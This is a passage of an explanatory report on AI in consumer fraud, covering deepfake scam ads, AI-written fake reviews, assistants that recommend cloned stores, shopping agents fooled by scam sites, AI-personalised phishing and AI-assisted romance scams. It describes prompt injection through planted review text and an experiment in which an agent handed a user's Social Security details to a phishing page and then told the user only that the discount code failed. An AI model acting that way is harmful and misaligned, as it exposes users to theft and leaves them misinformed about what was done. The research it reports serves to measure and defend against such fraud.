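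European regulators may prove the bigger threat to Meta. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to assess and reduce the risk from scam ads, including AI-made impersonations of public figures (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It wants Meta to find out who is behind its ads, for instance by verifying advertisers. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover, or roughly $12 billion based on 2025 revenue. Meta "firmly" rejects the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), and can still contest them before the Commission decides.

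### Famous faces and invented ones

Most of the impersonations in the Commission's case promote investments, but scammers also use the method with household goods. In January 2024 The New York Times reported on Facebook ads in which Taylor Swift seemed to be giving away Le Creuset cookware. The ads combined real clips of Swift with an AI imitation of her voice, which said that a packaging error had left the company with thousands of sets it couldn't sell. The ads led to pages that imitated those of real media outlets, such as the Food Network, and included made-up testimonials. People who paid the shipping fee of about $10 received no cookware and were charged hidden monthly fees. Le Creuset said it had no such promotion with Swift.

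The endorsement got people to stop and look, and it made a giveaway seem plausible because Swift was known to like the brand. A fraudster could have used her photograph with a written quotation, as scammers did long before deepfakes. Nobody has measured how many more people the faked voice convinced.

An invented endorser is safer for the fraudster, because no celebrity will complain. The smiling investors that Meta's software offered to Horwitz were invented, and the retiring cap maker may have been too. An invented influencer, a made-up person with an account and followers, extends the same trick over months. This takes more work than a single ad, so it doesn't suit a fraudster who plans to close the store in a few weeks.

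### Why generated reviews are hard to spot

A shopper who distrusts an ad may check the reviews, but the owner of a fake store can write the reviews on its site. On a marketplace such as Amazon, a fraudster needs accounts to post from and, for a "verified purchase" label, an actual order, which the seller can secretly refund. A language model helps only with the text. It saves perhaps a minute of typing per review, because genuine reviews are short, averaging about 30 words in the sample of Amazon reviews that Meng and colleagues examined. It is more useful for varying the wording, since a person who writes 500 reviews of the same kettle starts to repeat phrases, which a platform can search for.

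Star ratings are vulnerable simply because they are averages. If a coat's honest reviews average 3 stars, 20 fake five-star reviews raise its rating to 4 when it has 20 honest reviews, but only to 3.02 when it has 2,000. New sellers, whom shoppers know least about, therefore have the most to gain from fake reviews.

In the study by Meng and colleagues, 288 British adults each judged 50 reviews of home and kitchen products, half of them from Amazon and half written by OpenAI's o1 model. They were no better than chance at telling the two apart and tended to judge reviews as real. They recognised 65.8% of the real reviews but only 35.8% of the fakes. People who felt sure of their answers did no better than people who didn't.

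A British government study from 2023, which Meng and colleagues cite, estimated that at least one in ten reviews on big shopping platforms was fake. If 100 of 1,000 reviews were fake and a shopper judged them as well as the people in the experiment did, the shopper would flag about 36 of the fakes and 308 genuine reviews. About 10% of the flagged reviews would be fake, the same share as among all 1,000, so the shopper's judgment would not help to identify fakes.

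People consistently distrusted positive reviews. They caught fake positive reviews more often than fake negative ones, but they also wrongly suspected many real positive reviews. This distrust gives shoppers some protection against sellers who post fake praise for their own products, but none against sellers who post fake complaints about a competitor's.

Seven language models that took the same test scored between 35.6% and 50%, and caught only 9% of the fakes. One of them, Grok-3, classified every review as real. These were leading models in March 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how models in December 2026 would perform. They also had no specific training for the task. Meng and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people struggled but a purpose-trained detector did well, though other research suggests that such detectors may fail on text from models that weren't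 covered in their training.

Even a perfect detector of AI text would misjudge some reviews. The experiment counted a review as fake if a machine wrote it. That definition would wrongly include an honest buyer's complaint tidied up by a chatbot, and would miss paid praise written by a person who had never seen the product. The proof of purchase that Meng and colleagues call for avoids both mistakes.

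### The law on fake reviews

Lawmakers have mostly banned false reviews regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote them. The FTC's rule on consumer reviews and testimonials, which took effect in October 2024, forbids businesses to write, buy or sell reviews by people who don't exist or who never used the product. The FTC gave AI-generated reviews as an example when it announced the rule. The ban also covers celebrity testimonials, so it would apply to the fake Swift endorsement. A business that knowingly breaks the rule risks a penalty of more than $50,000 per violation, but a website that merely hosts other people's fake reviews does not break it.

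Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has banned fake reviews since April 2025 and requires businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to keep fakes out. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine offenders up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court. European Union law has banned fake reviews since May 2022 and requires traders who claim that reviews come from real customers to take reasonable steps to check.

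The duty on publishers matters most for fake stores, because a $50,000 penalty does little to deter a shop with an invented owner that will be gone by the time anyone investigates. Amazon and Google are easy to find and have a lot to lose. In 2025, the CMA got both companies to promise to act against fake reviews and the businesses that profit from them, in cases it had opened under older law.

American enforcement began more gently, with warning letters that the FTC sent to ten companies in December 2025 about possible breaches of its rule. That same month, the FTC reversed its best-known action on generated reviews. In 2024 it had accused Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, of providing a tool that turned a few words from a user into a review full of invented details, and Rytr had agreed to an order to stop offering it. The FTC set the order aside, saying that the complaint hadn't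 shown a violation of the law and that the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation.

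## AI assistants that recommend stores and make purchases

Some shoppers ask an AI assistant such as ChatGPT where to buy, so they never see a store's ads or read its reviews. The assistant has little more information to judge a store by than they would. Shopping agents are AI systems that search and compare on a user's behalf, and some also complete the purchase.

### How a fake store gets into an answer

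When a shopper asks an AI assistant where to buy a Russell & Bromley handbag, for example, the assistant runs one or more web searches based on the question. A search index returns a list of pages, and software passes text from some of them to the language model. The model writes a short answer based on that text and adds links. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, and it lets a model that finished training months ago include current prices in its answer.

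A fake store can enter an AI assistant's results when the search index returns its pages. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) points out that the model must then judge an unfamiliar source immediately, with limited information. A cloned site is hard to judge from its text because the text is copied from the real shop. The assistant's answer may also give only a name, a price and a link, leaving out details that would have put a shopper off, such as a clumsy layout or a countdown clock.

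An AI assistant can expose a shopper to fraud by retrieving a fraudulent page, inventing a web address, or following instructions that someone has planted in a page. A model that answers from memory generates an address that resembles those in its training data. If nobody owns that address, a fraudster can register it. Planted instructions can work because the model receives the user's request and the page's contents as one run of text, so it can mistake a sentence in the page for part of its task.

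Each fault needs its own fix. Removing a cloned site from the search index doesn't stop an assistant from inventing web addresses. Removing cloned sites and keeping a list of genuine addresses don't help if the text planted to manipulate the assistant is in a review on a genuine marketplace.

### The Russell & Bromley clones

In June 2026 The Guardian reported that Ask Silver, a British scam-checking service, had found fake stores in ChatGPT's answers. When Ask Silver asked for popular Russell & Bromley purses and bags, ChatGPT listed products, prices and links to sources, and some of the links led to cloned sites offering up to 80% off, according to Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results* (2026). Ask Silver also found clones of the homeware chain Dunelm among ChatGPT's sources.

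Russell & Bromley was especially easy to copy because it had just collapsed. Administrators took over in January 2026, and the retailer Next bought the brand. According to TechSpot, customers kept searching for the shop after it no longer had its own official website, so the clones had less competition.

National Trading Standards' *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers* attributes the recommendations to criminals who plant malicious documents in the data that models learn from. The British enforcement body cites research showing that a fairly small number of documents can corrupt even a large model. That makes poisoning possible, but it isn't evidence that anyone did it in this case, and Ask Silver's own spokeswoman called it only a possibility. OpenAI replied that it had removed the fraudulent sites from its search index, which would fix bad retrieval but not a model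 that had learned the addresses in training. The fraudsters may simply have put up convincing copies of real sites, which a search system then found.

National Trading Standards also says the clones were getting hundreds of visitors a day through AI recommendations. It doesn't explain how Ask Silver measured this or how many visitors paid. There are documented cases of AI recommending the clones, but nobody has shown that AI built them.

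### How often assistants show risky shops

In September 2026, Podqi, a company that protects brands against counterfeits, tested how often AI assistants recommend risky sites. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions about 151 brands and collected 6,795 answers over two rounds, according to *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026). The questions included what the top websites were for buying a brand and what regional websites it had. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, or about 9% overall. The Verge reported the results in November.

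Podqi's "risky" category covered stores posing as the brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned domains. Abandoned domains aren't currently used for fraud, although a fraudster may buy one later. Podqi also counted every mention of a risky site, including warnings against it.

Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that, of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% included it without comment and only 9% warned the shopper away. Out of 100 answers, about nine showed a risky site, and five of those recommended it. ChatGPT warned most often, in 24% of its answers that showed a risky site. Even so, about 6% of all its answers showed a risky site without a warning, which is more than the share of Gemini's answers that showed a risky site at all.

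Results varied considerably with the kind of question. When asked about regional shops and international delivery, the assistants brought up risky sites 16% of the time, and they sometimes made up regional shops for brands that had none. Well-known brands fared about twice as well as small ones, but Perplexity named an unaffiliated site as the official store of Stüssy, a famous streetwear label, and called it the best starting point for "guaranteed authentic items".

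Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026) puts Podqi's result at more than 18% of answers, rather than 9%. This can't be the same measure, because no mix of 15%, 8% and 4% averages 18%. It can't come from a single round either, because the share was 12% in the first round and 7% in the second. The 18% is most likely a wider count, since it refers to answers that "drew on a fake, infringing or invalid website". That could include pages an assistant consulted without showing them, and links that merely failed. This explanation is a guess based on the wording, so the 9% is safer to quote.

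Netcraft got a far lower figure when it tested four assistants in June 2026, and a far higher one in an older test. The figures differ mostly because the tests used different questions and ways of counting.

| Test | Questions | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podqi, September 2026 | Where to buy 151 brands | Fake stores, suspected counterfeit sellers, abandoned domains | about 9% of answers |
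| Netcraft, June 2026 | Account pages of very large banks and shops | Live malicious links | 1.7% of answers |
| Netcraft, 2025 | Login pages of 50 brands | Any address the brand did not control | 34% of addresses |

The 2025 test described in Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* mostly concerned addresses that the model invented. The model, which SC Media's *Incorrect links output by LLMs could lead to phishing, researchers say* identifies as OpenAI's GPT-4.1, gave 131 addresses. Nearly 30% were unregistered, parked or otherwise inactive, and another 5% belonged to unrelated businesses. Fraudsters could therefore exploit most of the wrong addresses but had not yet done so.

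By June 2026 the danger was more immediate, because the assistants were searching the live web and the malicious links in Netcraft's count led to sites that attackers already controlled. Only 0.28% of the 20,706 links were malicious, but a typical answer contained about seven links, so the share of answers with at least one malicious link was six times as high. One assistant, asked for the official website of the American department store Kohl's, recommended a fake store that seemed to use AI-generated images. Microsoft's Copilot put a fake Wells Fargo login page first in its list.

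Google and OpenAI responded to Podqi's findings by saying that they were still improving their answers and their protection against fraudulent sites, according to Antipov. Perplexity pointed to its good results in independent tests and conceded that no service is perfectly accurate. None of these tests measured how many real shoppers clicked a bad link or lost money. Podqi and Netcraft both sell protection to brands, and their test questions came from a list rather than from shoppers.

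### How little evidence an assistant needs

Fraudsters can invent a brand instead of copying a known one, and it can be easy to convince an AI assistant that the brand exists. Fractl, a marketing agency, made up a company with no website or customers and placed it beside five real competitors in simulated search results. Six of nine models recommended it in 94% to 100% of runs, ConsumerAffairs reports. Two others recommended it less often or added caveats. Only the newest model, Claude Fable 5, consistently left the company out and explained that it couldn't verify the company.

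Fractl gave the models their search results, so its test did not measure whether a page could get into the search index. The marketer Deana Burke tested that step with an invented deodorant. Burke bought a cheap domain, put up three pages of copy and published one article elsewhere. Three weeks later ChatGPT and other assistants were recommending the deodorant, according to MediaPost's *Phony Deodorant Brand Is Quickly Recommended By AI* (2026). This is a single case, and because nobody sold the deodorant, there were no dissatisfied customers to post warnings.

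A test by the security company F-Secure suggests that warnings don't always help much. Squire, in *Cozy Sweater, Cold Scam*, describes an advertisement much like the cap makers', in which an elderly artisan was retiring and selling off hand-made knitwear. The shop belonged to a known network of fake stores. Squire gave ChatGPT's Shopping Research feature a description of a sweater from the ad and part of the shop's name. ChatGPT found the sweater, repeated the story of the retirement sale, gave the price as $59.99 instead of $199 and added that only six were left. It also mentioned some negative reviews and sensibly advised paying by credit card. But it presented the reviews as a reason to be careful with a real bargain, when they were evidence that the bargain was fake.

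### Agents that spend the money

A person who gets a bad recommendation can still look at the site and leave, but a shopping agent may complete the purchase without such a pause. The agent prompts a language model for the next step, carries out that step, gives the model the resulting page, and repeats the process until it has placed the order.

Sumsub (2025) describes an early test market, built by Microsoft and Arizona State University, in which 100 buyer agents and 300 seller agents traded with fake money. The buyers tended to take the first offer that seemed good enough. ArnoldIT's *Smart Shopping* (2025) reports that replying fast gave a seller an advantage 10 to 30 times greater than better quality did. The researchers then tried six kinds of manipulation, from fake credentials to planted instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its small open model gpt-oss-20b sent all their payments to malicious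 sellers, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted, though all three models are now old.

The newer experiments still find large differences between models. In *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, Manic (2026) sent nine models Christmas shopping 6,156 times for the website optimisation project No Hacks. They bought what Manic calls an obviously fake deal in 37% of the runs, and only Claude Opus never bought it. If each model had an equal share of the runs, the other eight averaged about 42% and Claude Opus had 684 runs. Even with no failures in 684 runs, its true failure rate could be up to about 0.4%, which would matter to a company whose agent made a million purchases.

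*ScamWorld* (2026), a November preprint, used whole scam websites built from tricks seen in real frauds. One of these frauds began with a search for a "rolling tv on wheels". The top sponsored result redirected to a fake store posing as the supermarket chain Aldi, with false certification badges and a false count of remaining stock. The ad held that position even though Google's AI overview correctly stated that Aldi sells no such television.

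Agents running on six leading models fell for between 11% and 35% of the scams in *ScamWorld*. *ScamWorld* also includes 53 legitimate sites built in the same way, because an agent that refuses to buy anything would get a perfect score on scams alone. The percentages are failure rates on a set of scams, so how often an agent loses money while shopping also depends on how often it meets a scam. For example, an agent that meets one fake store in every 200 trips and falls for a third of them would be cheated about once in 600 trips.

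The buyers in Squire's experiment with free furniture were language models, so its results are directly relevant to AI agents, though they are only weak evidence about people.

AI shopping agents do not respond to every sales tactic that works on people. Sabbah and Acar (2026), in *Research*, tested eight common tactics on four models, and only product ratings consistently influenced the models much as they influence people. Struck-through prices and claims of scarcity had mixed effects or even made the models less likely to choose a product. Fraudsters who target agents therefore have reason to rely less on countdown clocks and more on fake reviews, which language models have been poor at detecting.

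### When the page gives the orders

Planted text can do harm even when the shop and the product are genuine. *Can AI Shopping Agents Be Trusted?* describes an agent that Kankaala built for F-Secure and sent to buy a spring coat on a mock marketplace. The agent's memory held the details needed to place an order, along with the user's birth date and the last four digits of their Social Security number. One review mentioned a discount available from another site, which was a phishing page.

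In 88 of 100 runs the agent never opened the page. In the other 12 it opened it and filled in the user's name, date of birth and Social Security details to get a discount. Afterwards it almost never told the user it had shared them. Instead, it reported only that the discount code couldn't be found or didn't work.

Kankaala had made the agent easy to fool by using a small, cheap Claude model and loose instructions, on the theory that companies will cut costs in the same way. Better models and tighter instructions would probably lower the 12%. The more lasting finding is that the agent seemed to ignore blunt commands to drop its task but sometimes followed a suggestion that fitted the task, such as looking for a discount, which a good shopping agent should do. A filter for suspicious commands would have trouble catching such a suggestion, because a helpful customer might have written the same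 sentence. It would be safer not to give the agent access to the Social Security number, since a coat shop doesn't need it.

### What a record of permission proves

When an AI agent places an order, the bank needs to know that the cardholder asked for it. Visa, Mastercard and Google have each designed a way to record the cardholder's approval.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses "mandates", which are cryptographically signed statements that show who approved them and reveal any later change. If the user is present, they approve a specific basket and price. If they want the agent to buy while they are away, they sign an instruction in advance, with limits such as "a winter coat, up to $100, this week". Visa and Mastercard launched schemes in 2025 that use tokens, which are substitute card numbers. The network ties each token to one agent and to the conditions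 the cardholder has approved, and it can refuse a payment that doesn't meet those conditions.

Payment tokens that work only for one agent and within set limits offer protection against card theft. A thief who captures an ordinary card number through a cloned checkout page can use it elsewhere, but a stolen token is much less useful.

Signed purchase authorisations do not stop a fake shop from advertising a coat for $80 and never sending it. If the user asked for a coat under $100, the order passes every check because the right agent placed it, the signature is valid and the price is within the limit. The signed record proves what the buyer allowed, but it cannot establish whether the seller has any coats. If anything, a valid record makes it harder for the buyer to argue that the payment was unauthorised, which can affect the right to a refund.

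A buyer who approves a finished basket can see the shop's name and look it up. If the buyer instead signs a mandate in advance for a coat at a given price, the agent may choose a shop the buyer has never heard of, and may be the only one to look at the site before paying.

Even with a valid permission, an agent may not buy what the user wanted. Visa had 22 agents shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, for buyers who revealed only some of their needs at first. The agents succeeded about 57% of the time, according to Roberts (2026), in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*. The best two, from Google and Meta, succeeded 82% of the time. The test measured how well agents chose suitable products, not whether they could spot fraud, and in many of the failures the agent bought the wrong thing. Roberts notes that it is still unclear who should bear the loss when an agent makes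 a rogue purchase.

### The same models as scam checkers

*ScamWorld* also asked the agents directly to assess the websites, and they recognised many of the ones that had deceived them while they were shopping. So at least part of the problem is the task they were given, not a lack of knowledge. An agent told to find a cheap television concentrates on finding one, and starts to notice signs of fraud, such as a throwaway address, when it is asked whether the shop is honest.

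People already use AI to check for scams. Users send Ask Silver's AI checker a screenshot of an ad, message or website, and it looks for warning signs using official data and its own records. A different AI system had recommended the Russell & Bromley clones, and according to National Trading Standards, they came to light because thousands of people were using the checker. It is not known how many purchases such checkers prevent, and they help only people who are suspicious enough to ask.

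An agent's maker can have it run the check before every payment, even when nothing seems suspicious, but false alarms are a problem. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 shops, 20 of them fake, and its check catches 80% of the fakes but also flags 5% of the honest shops. It would block 16 fake shops and 49 honest ones. Many of the 49 would probably be new or small, because the evidence that a shop is honest comes mostly from its history. Claude Fable 5 was right to leave out Fractl's company because it could find no trace of it, but it would also find hardly any trace of a real coat shop in its first week.

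## Phishing messages and automated scam conversations

Phishers contact shoppers directly, whereas the owner of a fake store has to draw them in. Phishers usually pose as a firm the shopper already deals with. They may claim that a parcel is stuck until the shopper pays a small fee, offer a refund and ask which card to send it to, or warn of a strange login and link to a page for "confirming" the password.

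Most phishing uses the same text for everybody. In spear phishing, the phisher tailors the message to one recipient. That works better, but it used to take too long to be worthwhile for a theft of $80. Language models make the tailoring quick, and they can also keep the conversation going when the recipient replies.

### How a targeted message is made

A phisher starts by gathering facts about the target. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, researchers did this by hand for four people, which took about 23 minutes per person, plus another 10 to write each email. A language model connected to a search engine can read the same staff pages and social media posts and condense them into a profile in under a minute. It can't look up what someone has ordered, so to put the right item and order number in a refund message, the phisher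 needs records stolen from the shop or access to the customer's account.

That gap matters less for shopping frauds. Many people are expecting a parcel on any given day, so a phisher who texts a million numbers about a held delivery will guess right about many of them. A security warning in the name of a very large bank will likewise reach many of its customers. Public facts about a person's job help far more with an email that poses as a conference invitation, and researchers have mostly tested emails of that kind.

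*SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 56 papers on phishing written by language models. The papers broadly agree that such phishing has fewer spelling and grammar mistakes than older phishing and reads more like routine business mail. It also tends to combine more kinds of persuasion, such as an appeal to authority and a deadline. These changes make little difference to a twenty-word parcel text, which a phisher could always copy from the courier's real one. The model is more useful for translating the text and varying its wording to get past filters.

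Sending the message is the step that AI changes least, since the phisher still needs a domain or phone number to send from. Some recipients reply with questions, such as which order a refund is for. Phishers once had to answer these replies themselves or lose the recipient, but a language model can answer immediately, at any hour, in the recipient's own language.

### What the experiments on people found

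In the best-known test, from 2024, researchers recruited 101 people around universities and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. An automated tool looked each person up, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, wrote the message. The tool found accurate and useful information for 88% of the targets and the wrong person for 4%. Of the people who received fully automated emails, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts. The rate was 56% for AI emails that a person had checked and 12% for an ordinary spam email. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) give the same rates in the journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*.

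The AI and the human experts had different tasks, so their similar click rates are hard to compare. The experts wrote one email about research jobs and sent it to their whole group of about 25, while the AI researched each recipient separately. The participants had also given their university and field when they signed up, which made them easier to find. With about 25 people in a group, one person's click changes the rate by about four percentage points.

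Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) made a fairer and much larger comparison in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They emailed 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular phishing training. Given only an email address, small open models running on the researchers' own hardware searched the web, wrote a profile, chose a plausible sender and drafted the email. A senior researcher did the same by hand for 100 people, with five minutes for research and two for writing each email. Everyone else got a generic email, either an AI-written survey invitation or a password message adapted from earlier training.

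| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by hand | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Generic, written by hand | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |

(The paper gives 10.0% for the emails personalised by AI, which is the share of emails sent, not delivered.)

In a study by Czybik and colleagues, AI personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8 among people with public information online, at a cost of three cents an email. The researchers conclude that it almost tripled the rate, but this probably overstates the effect, because most people who got a generic email had no public information online, and such people clicked less. The factor of 1.8 comes from comparing the personalised emails with about 600 generic ones sent to people who did have a public profile, roughly 6% of whom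 clicked.

Personalised emails did not work better when the models had more information about the recipient. People with the longest profiles clicked on 6.3% of them, about half the rate of everyone else and hardly more often than similar people clicked on generic emails. Czybik and colleagues suspect that the models, given more material, paraphrased it and moved away from the concrete details that make an email convincing. Their measurements support this only modestly. The typical email reused 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% of those in a shorter one, which seems too small a difference to halve the click rate. People with a lot about them online may instead be warier of strangers who write to them.

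*AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, argues that the real danger is greater than the results suggest, because the models were simple and the staff had been trained and warned. Without the warning, staff would probably have clicked more often, but on the generic emails too. The point about better models is stronger. Handwritten emails drew more than twice as many clicks as the AI-written ones using the same kind of information, so the models had plenty of room to improve, and a good model of December 2026 may already have closed some of the gap.

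Even at 10%, the AI cost far less per click than writing by hand. At a hypothetical wage of $15 an hour, seven minutes of work costs $1.75, so each click costs about $7 by hand, compared with about 29 cents with the AI. A phisher with an endless supply of addresses could instead send generic mail, which costs almost nothing to write. Personalising makes more sense when the targets are limited, for example to the customers of one shop.

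Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, tested AI-written emails on 108 older volunteers in California. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the researchers used nine emails generated with five chatbots. One email offered free coffee at a charity event. The researchers sent 268 messages and 12 people clicked, which is 11% of the volunteers and 4.5% of the messages. The test included no human-written emails, so it can't show whether AI made any difference. Emails from Meta's model drew eight of the 12 clicks, but the emails also differed in subject, so the test doesn't show which chatbot is the most dangerous.

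These studies don't establish a single click rate for AI phishing, because students who expect marketing emails and university staff who expect a phishing test will behave differently whether a human or an AI writes to them. In their introduction, Chen and colleagues cite an industry report for "AI-enabled phishing operations" with click rates of up to 54%, compared with about 12% for traditional campaigns. The experiment with 101 volunteers produced the same two figures, so it seems that its results were later repeated as a statistic about criminals.

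### From a click to a loss

In a typical shopping fraud, a click alone doesn't cost the victim any money. Suppose 1,000 people get a message about a held parcel. A hundred click, 20 of them enter a card number, and the bank stops half of the payments. The click rate is 10%, but only 1% of recipients lose money, and that 1% is the value of c in the fraudster's accounts.

Doubling the clicks would double c only if the extra people who clicked were as likely to go on as the first hundred. Some may only be curious, and the fake page may look wrong or, like many of the AI-made login pages described earlier, fail to save what they type. One volunteer who fell for a test email, a retired physician aged 85, told Heiding and Lermen about nearly losing money not long before in a real phishing scam, which failed because the bank declined the transaction.

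Chen and colleagues found that most of the 56 papers check whether a message looks convincing, and few measure whether anyone clicks, discloses a secret or pays. There are good ethical reasons for this. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, for instance, asked people how suspicious emails seemed, because sending such emails to the people they targeted would have raised serious ethical concerns. But their answers can't be used to estimate losses.

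### How long scams build trust

Some frauds need weeks of conversation before the victim sends any money. In romance-baiting, the scammer poses as a friend or romantic partner and eventually steers the victim towards a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations in Southeast Asia. Most were low-level scammers, and most of these scammers had been trafficked.

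A scam conversation often begins with a text that seems to have gone to the wrong number. If the stranger answers, the operator spends the first few conversations learning about their job, family, daily routine and investment experience, and drops anyone who looks poor or sceptical. The others get friendly messages every day for weeks or months. The operator's invented character is usually well off, so that money doesn't seem to be the motive. One trafficking survivor had played a successful woman in the beauty industry, a business that most of the targeted men wouldn't ask much about.

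Once the victim trusts this person, a senior colleague takes over. The victim puts a little money into a fake trading platform, sees it grow and can often withdraw some of it. This withdrawal is unusually persuasive because, unlike a browser padlock or a good review, it costs the fraudster real money. The victim then invests much more. When the victim tries to withdraw that money, the fraudsters invent fees and freeze accounts until the victim gives up or has nothing left. The platform is cheap. Another survivor had heard from a team leader that a copy cost a little over $200.

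Talking to victims is the main expense in running a scam. In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on finding victims and building trust, almost entirely by text and from scripts. A language model could plausibly do this work.

### AI and human operators compared

Gressel and colleagues compared an AI agent with a human in simulated scam conversations. For seven days, 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community, chatted on WhatsApp with two partners they believed to be people. One was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods, and the other was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Both followed a similar plan and kept the conversation platonic. On the last day, each asked the volunteers to install a harmless app. About ten volunteers (46%) did so for the AI and about four (18%) for the human.

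The volunteers also trusted the AI more and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. One described talking to it as "almost addictive". It made some bad mistakes, such as forgetting a volunteer's name or introducing itself twice, but the volunteers overlooked them once it apologized for being forgetful.

The experiment gives decent evidence that a language model can keep up a friendship for a week without being found out, but much weaker evidence that AI would beat a real scammer. The employees had no experience of fraud and chatted as part of their ordinary duties, so they may just have been less attentive than the AI. The requests also differed, with the human recommending a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app. Because the volunteers had agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, the study can't show how many strangers would have answered the first message or gone on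 to send money.

When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. But the volunteers may have noticed oddities all week and had no reason to act on them, like the shopping agents that recognised scam sites only when asked.

Outside an experiment, it is hard for a victim to know whether a machine is writing. AARP, the American organisation for older people, reports that Ron O'Brien received an unsolicited email in May 2025 about a $300,000 job and was then interviewed by text on WhatsApp. O'Brien concluded that the interviewer was a chatbot because it processed and commented on his answers. He may be right, but his conclusion is an inference, because a person pasting each answer into ChatGPT and copying back the reply would have looked much the same.

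Gressel and colleagues asked 34 scam insiders about AI between late 2024 and 2025, and all 34 reported daily use of ChatGPT in their operations. Operators used it to translate, polish their tone and draft replies based on the conversation so far. Some groups were trying out ways for one worker to handle several victims at once. None of the insiders described an operation that had handed the whole trust-building stage to AI. They said the main obstacle was cost, because forced labour was still cheaper than paying for the models.

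### Two operations that AI companies disrupted

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), published in July, describes a network that very likely worked from Cambodia, probably in or near the border city of Poipet. OpenAI started investigating after a tip from WhatsApp and banned the network's accounts. Some members used dating profiles to lead people into cryptocurrency and gold investments, while others offered fake gambling bonuses or posed as police officers collecting fines.

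The scammers used ChatGPT for nearly every part of the scam, including writing and translating messages, developing their invented characters, and making pictures of passports, legal notices and a trading screen. OpenAI divides their method into a "ping" that makes contact, a "zing" that stirs up emotion and a "sting" that takes the money. A parcel scam follows the same steps, but the zing is brief worry about a missing delivery and the whole scam takes five minutes.

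AI use is well established in this case because OpenAI could see what the accounts had asked for. The harm is less certain because OpenAI couldn't verify the losses. The scammers' own messages suggest they may have dealt with hundreds of targets, and mention individual victims losing thousands of dollars.

Members of the network also used ChatGPT for office work. They made advertisements for "chatter" jobs in Poipet with flights and meals included, kept records of workers' debts and fines, and translated discussions about work permits and expired visas. Some conversations also mentioned what seemed to be detention and attempts to escape, so at least some of the people typing the messages may have been held captive.

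Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud their users, one of the operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The scammers in Cambodia made false profiles, but this network ran the apps themselves, much as a fraudster might run a fake store instead of posting a false listing on a marketplace. The owner of a fake dating app doesn't have to get past outside moderators or find victims among a genuine service's members, and can decide which profiles people see and what they must pay for. In its fraud cases, Anthropic found misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but not of the more capable Fable or Mythos.

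### Added to old methods, or replacing them

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the criminals and propagandists the company had banned were mostly adding AI to their existing methods. One scam network wanted the long dashes removed from its text, apparently because people had begun to treat them as a sign of AI. OpenAI also estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to commit them. This is encouraging, but the estimate compares numbers of uses, not amounts of money. One scammer's translated script may reach hundreds of people, and the count excludes any scam use that OpenAI failed to notice.

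The Cambodian network of July 2026 fits OpenAI's description well. It had workers, fines and job advertisements, and it used ChatGPT throughout its operation to help run several traditional frauds. The interviews by Gressel and colleagues also support OpenAI's description.

The best evidence of fuller automation comes from espionage. Anthropic describes a Russian group whose AI workflows chose and registered domains, set up the servers, sent the phishing emails and watched for successful break-ins. People stepped in mainly to refine the instructions. In most of the hacking operations in Anthropic's report, AI carried out or directed the work. Anthropic says it selected notable and novel cases, so they don't show what is typical. But a fraudster sending fake refund emails must follow the same steps as the spies, and the German university experiment showed that small free models could already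 handle the research and writing in 2026.

That experiment also shows that AI companies can't see some misuse of AI. OpenAI and Anthropic learn about misuse from their own customers' accounts, and a fraudster who runs an open model on a rented computer has no account with either, so their reports could miss the most automated frauds. So far, experiments and at least one spy operation have demonstrated fully automated phishing, and it would be surprising if no fraudsters used it. In the documented cases of long scams, people still run the conversations.

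Gressel and colleagues expect that to change as models get cheaper and police raids make it riskier to keep hundreds of workers in one building. They expect human workers to keep handling the last stage, when the victim hands over the money, for longer. Insiders told them that only the most skilled staff handle this stage, because one clumsy reply can waste weeks of work.

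## Cloned voices and faces

People who doubt a written message may ask to speak to the sender. This used to be a good check because imitating a colleague's voice was much harder than imitating their writing. Cheap voice cloning has made it less reliable, and seeing the colleague on a video call is no longer proof of identity either.

### From a short recording to a voice

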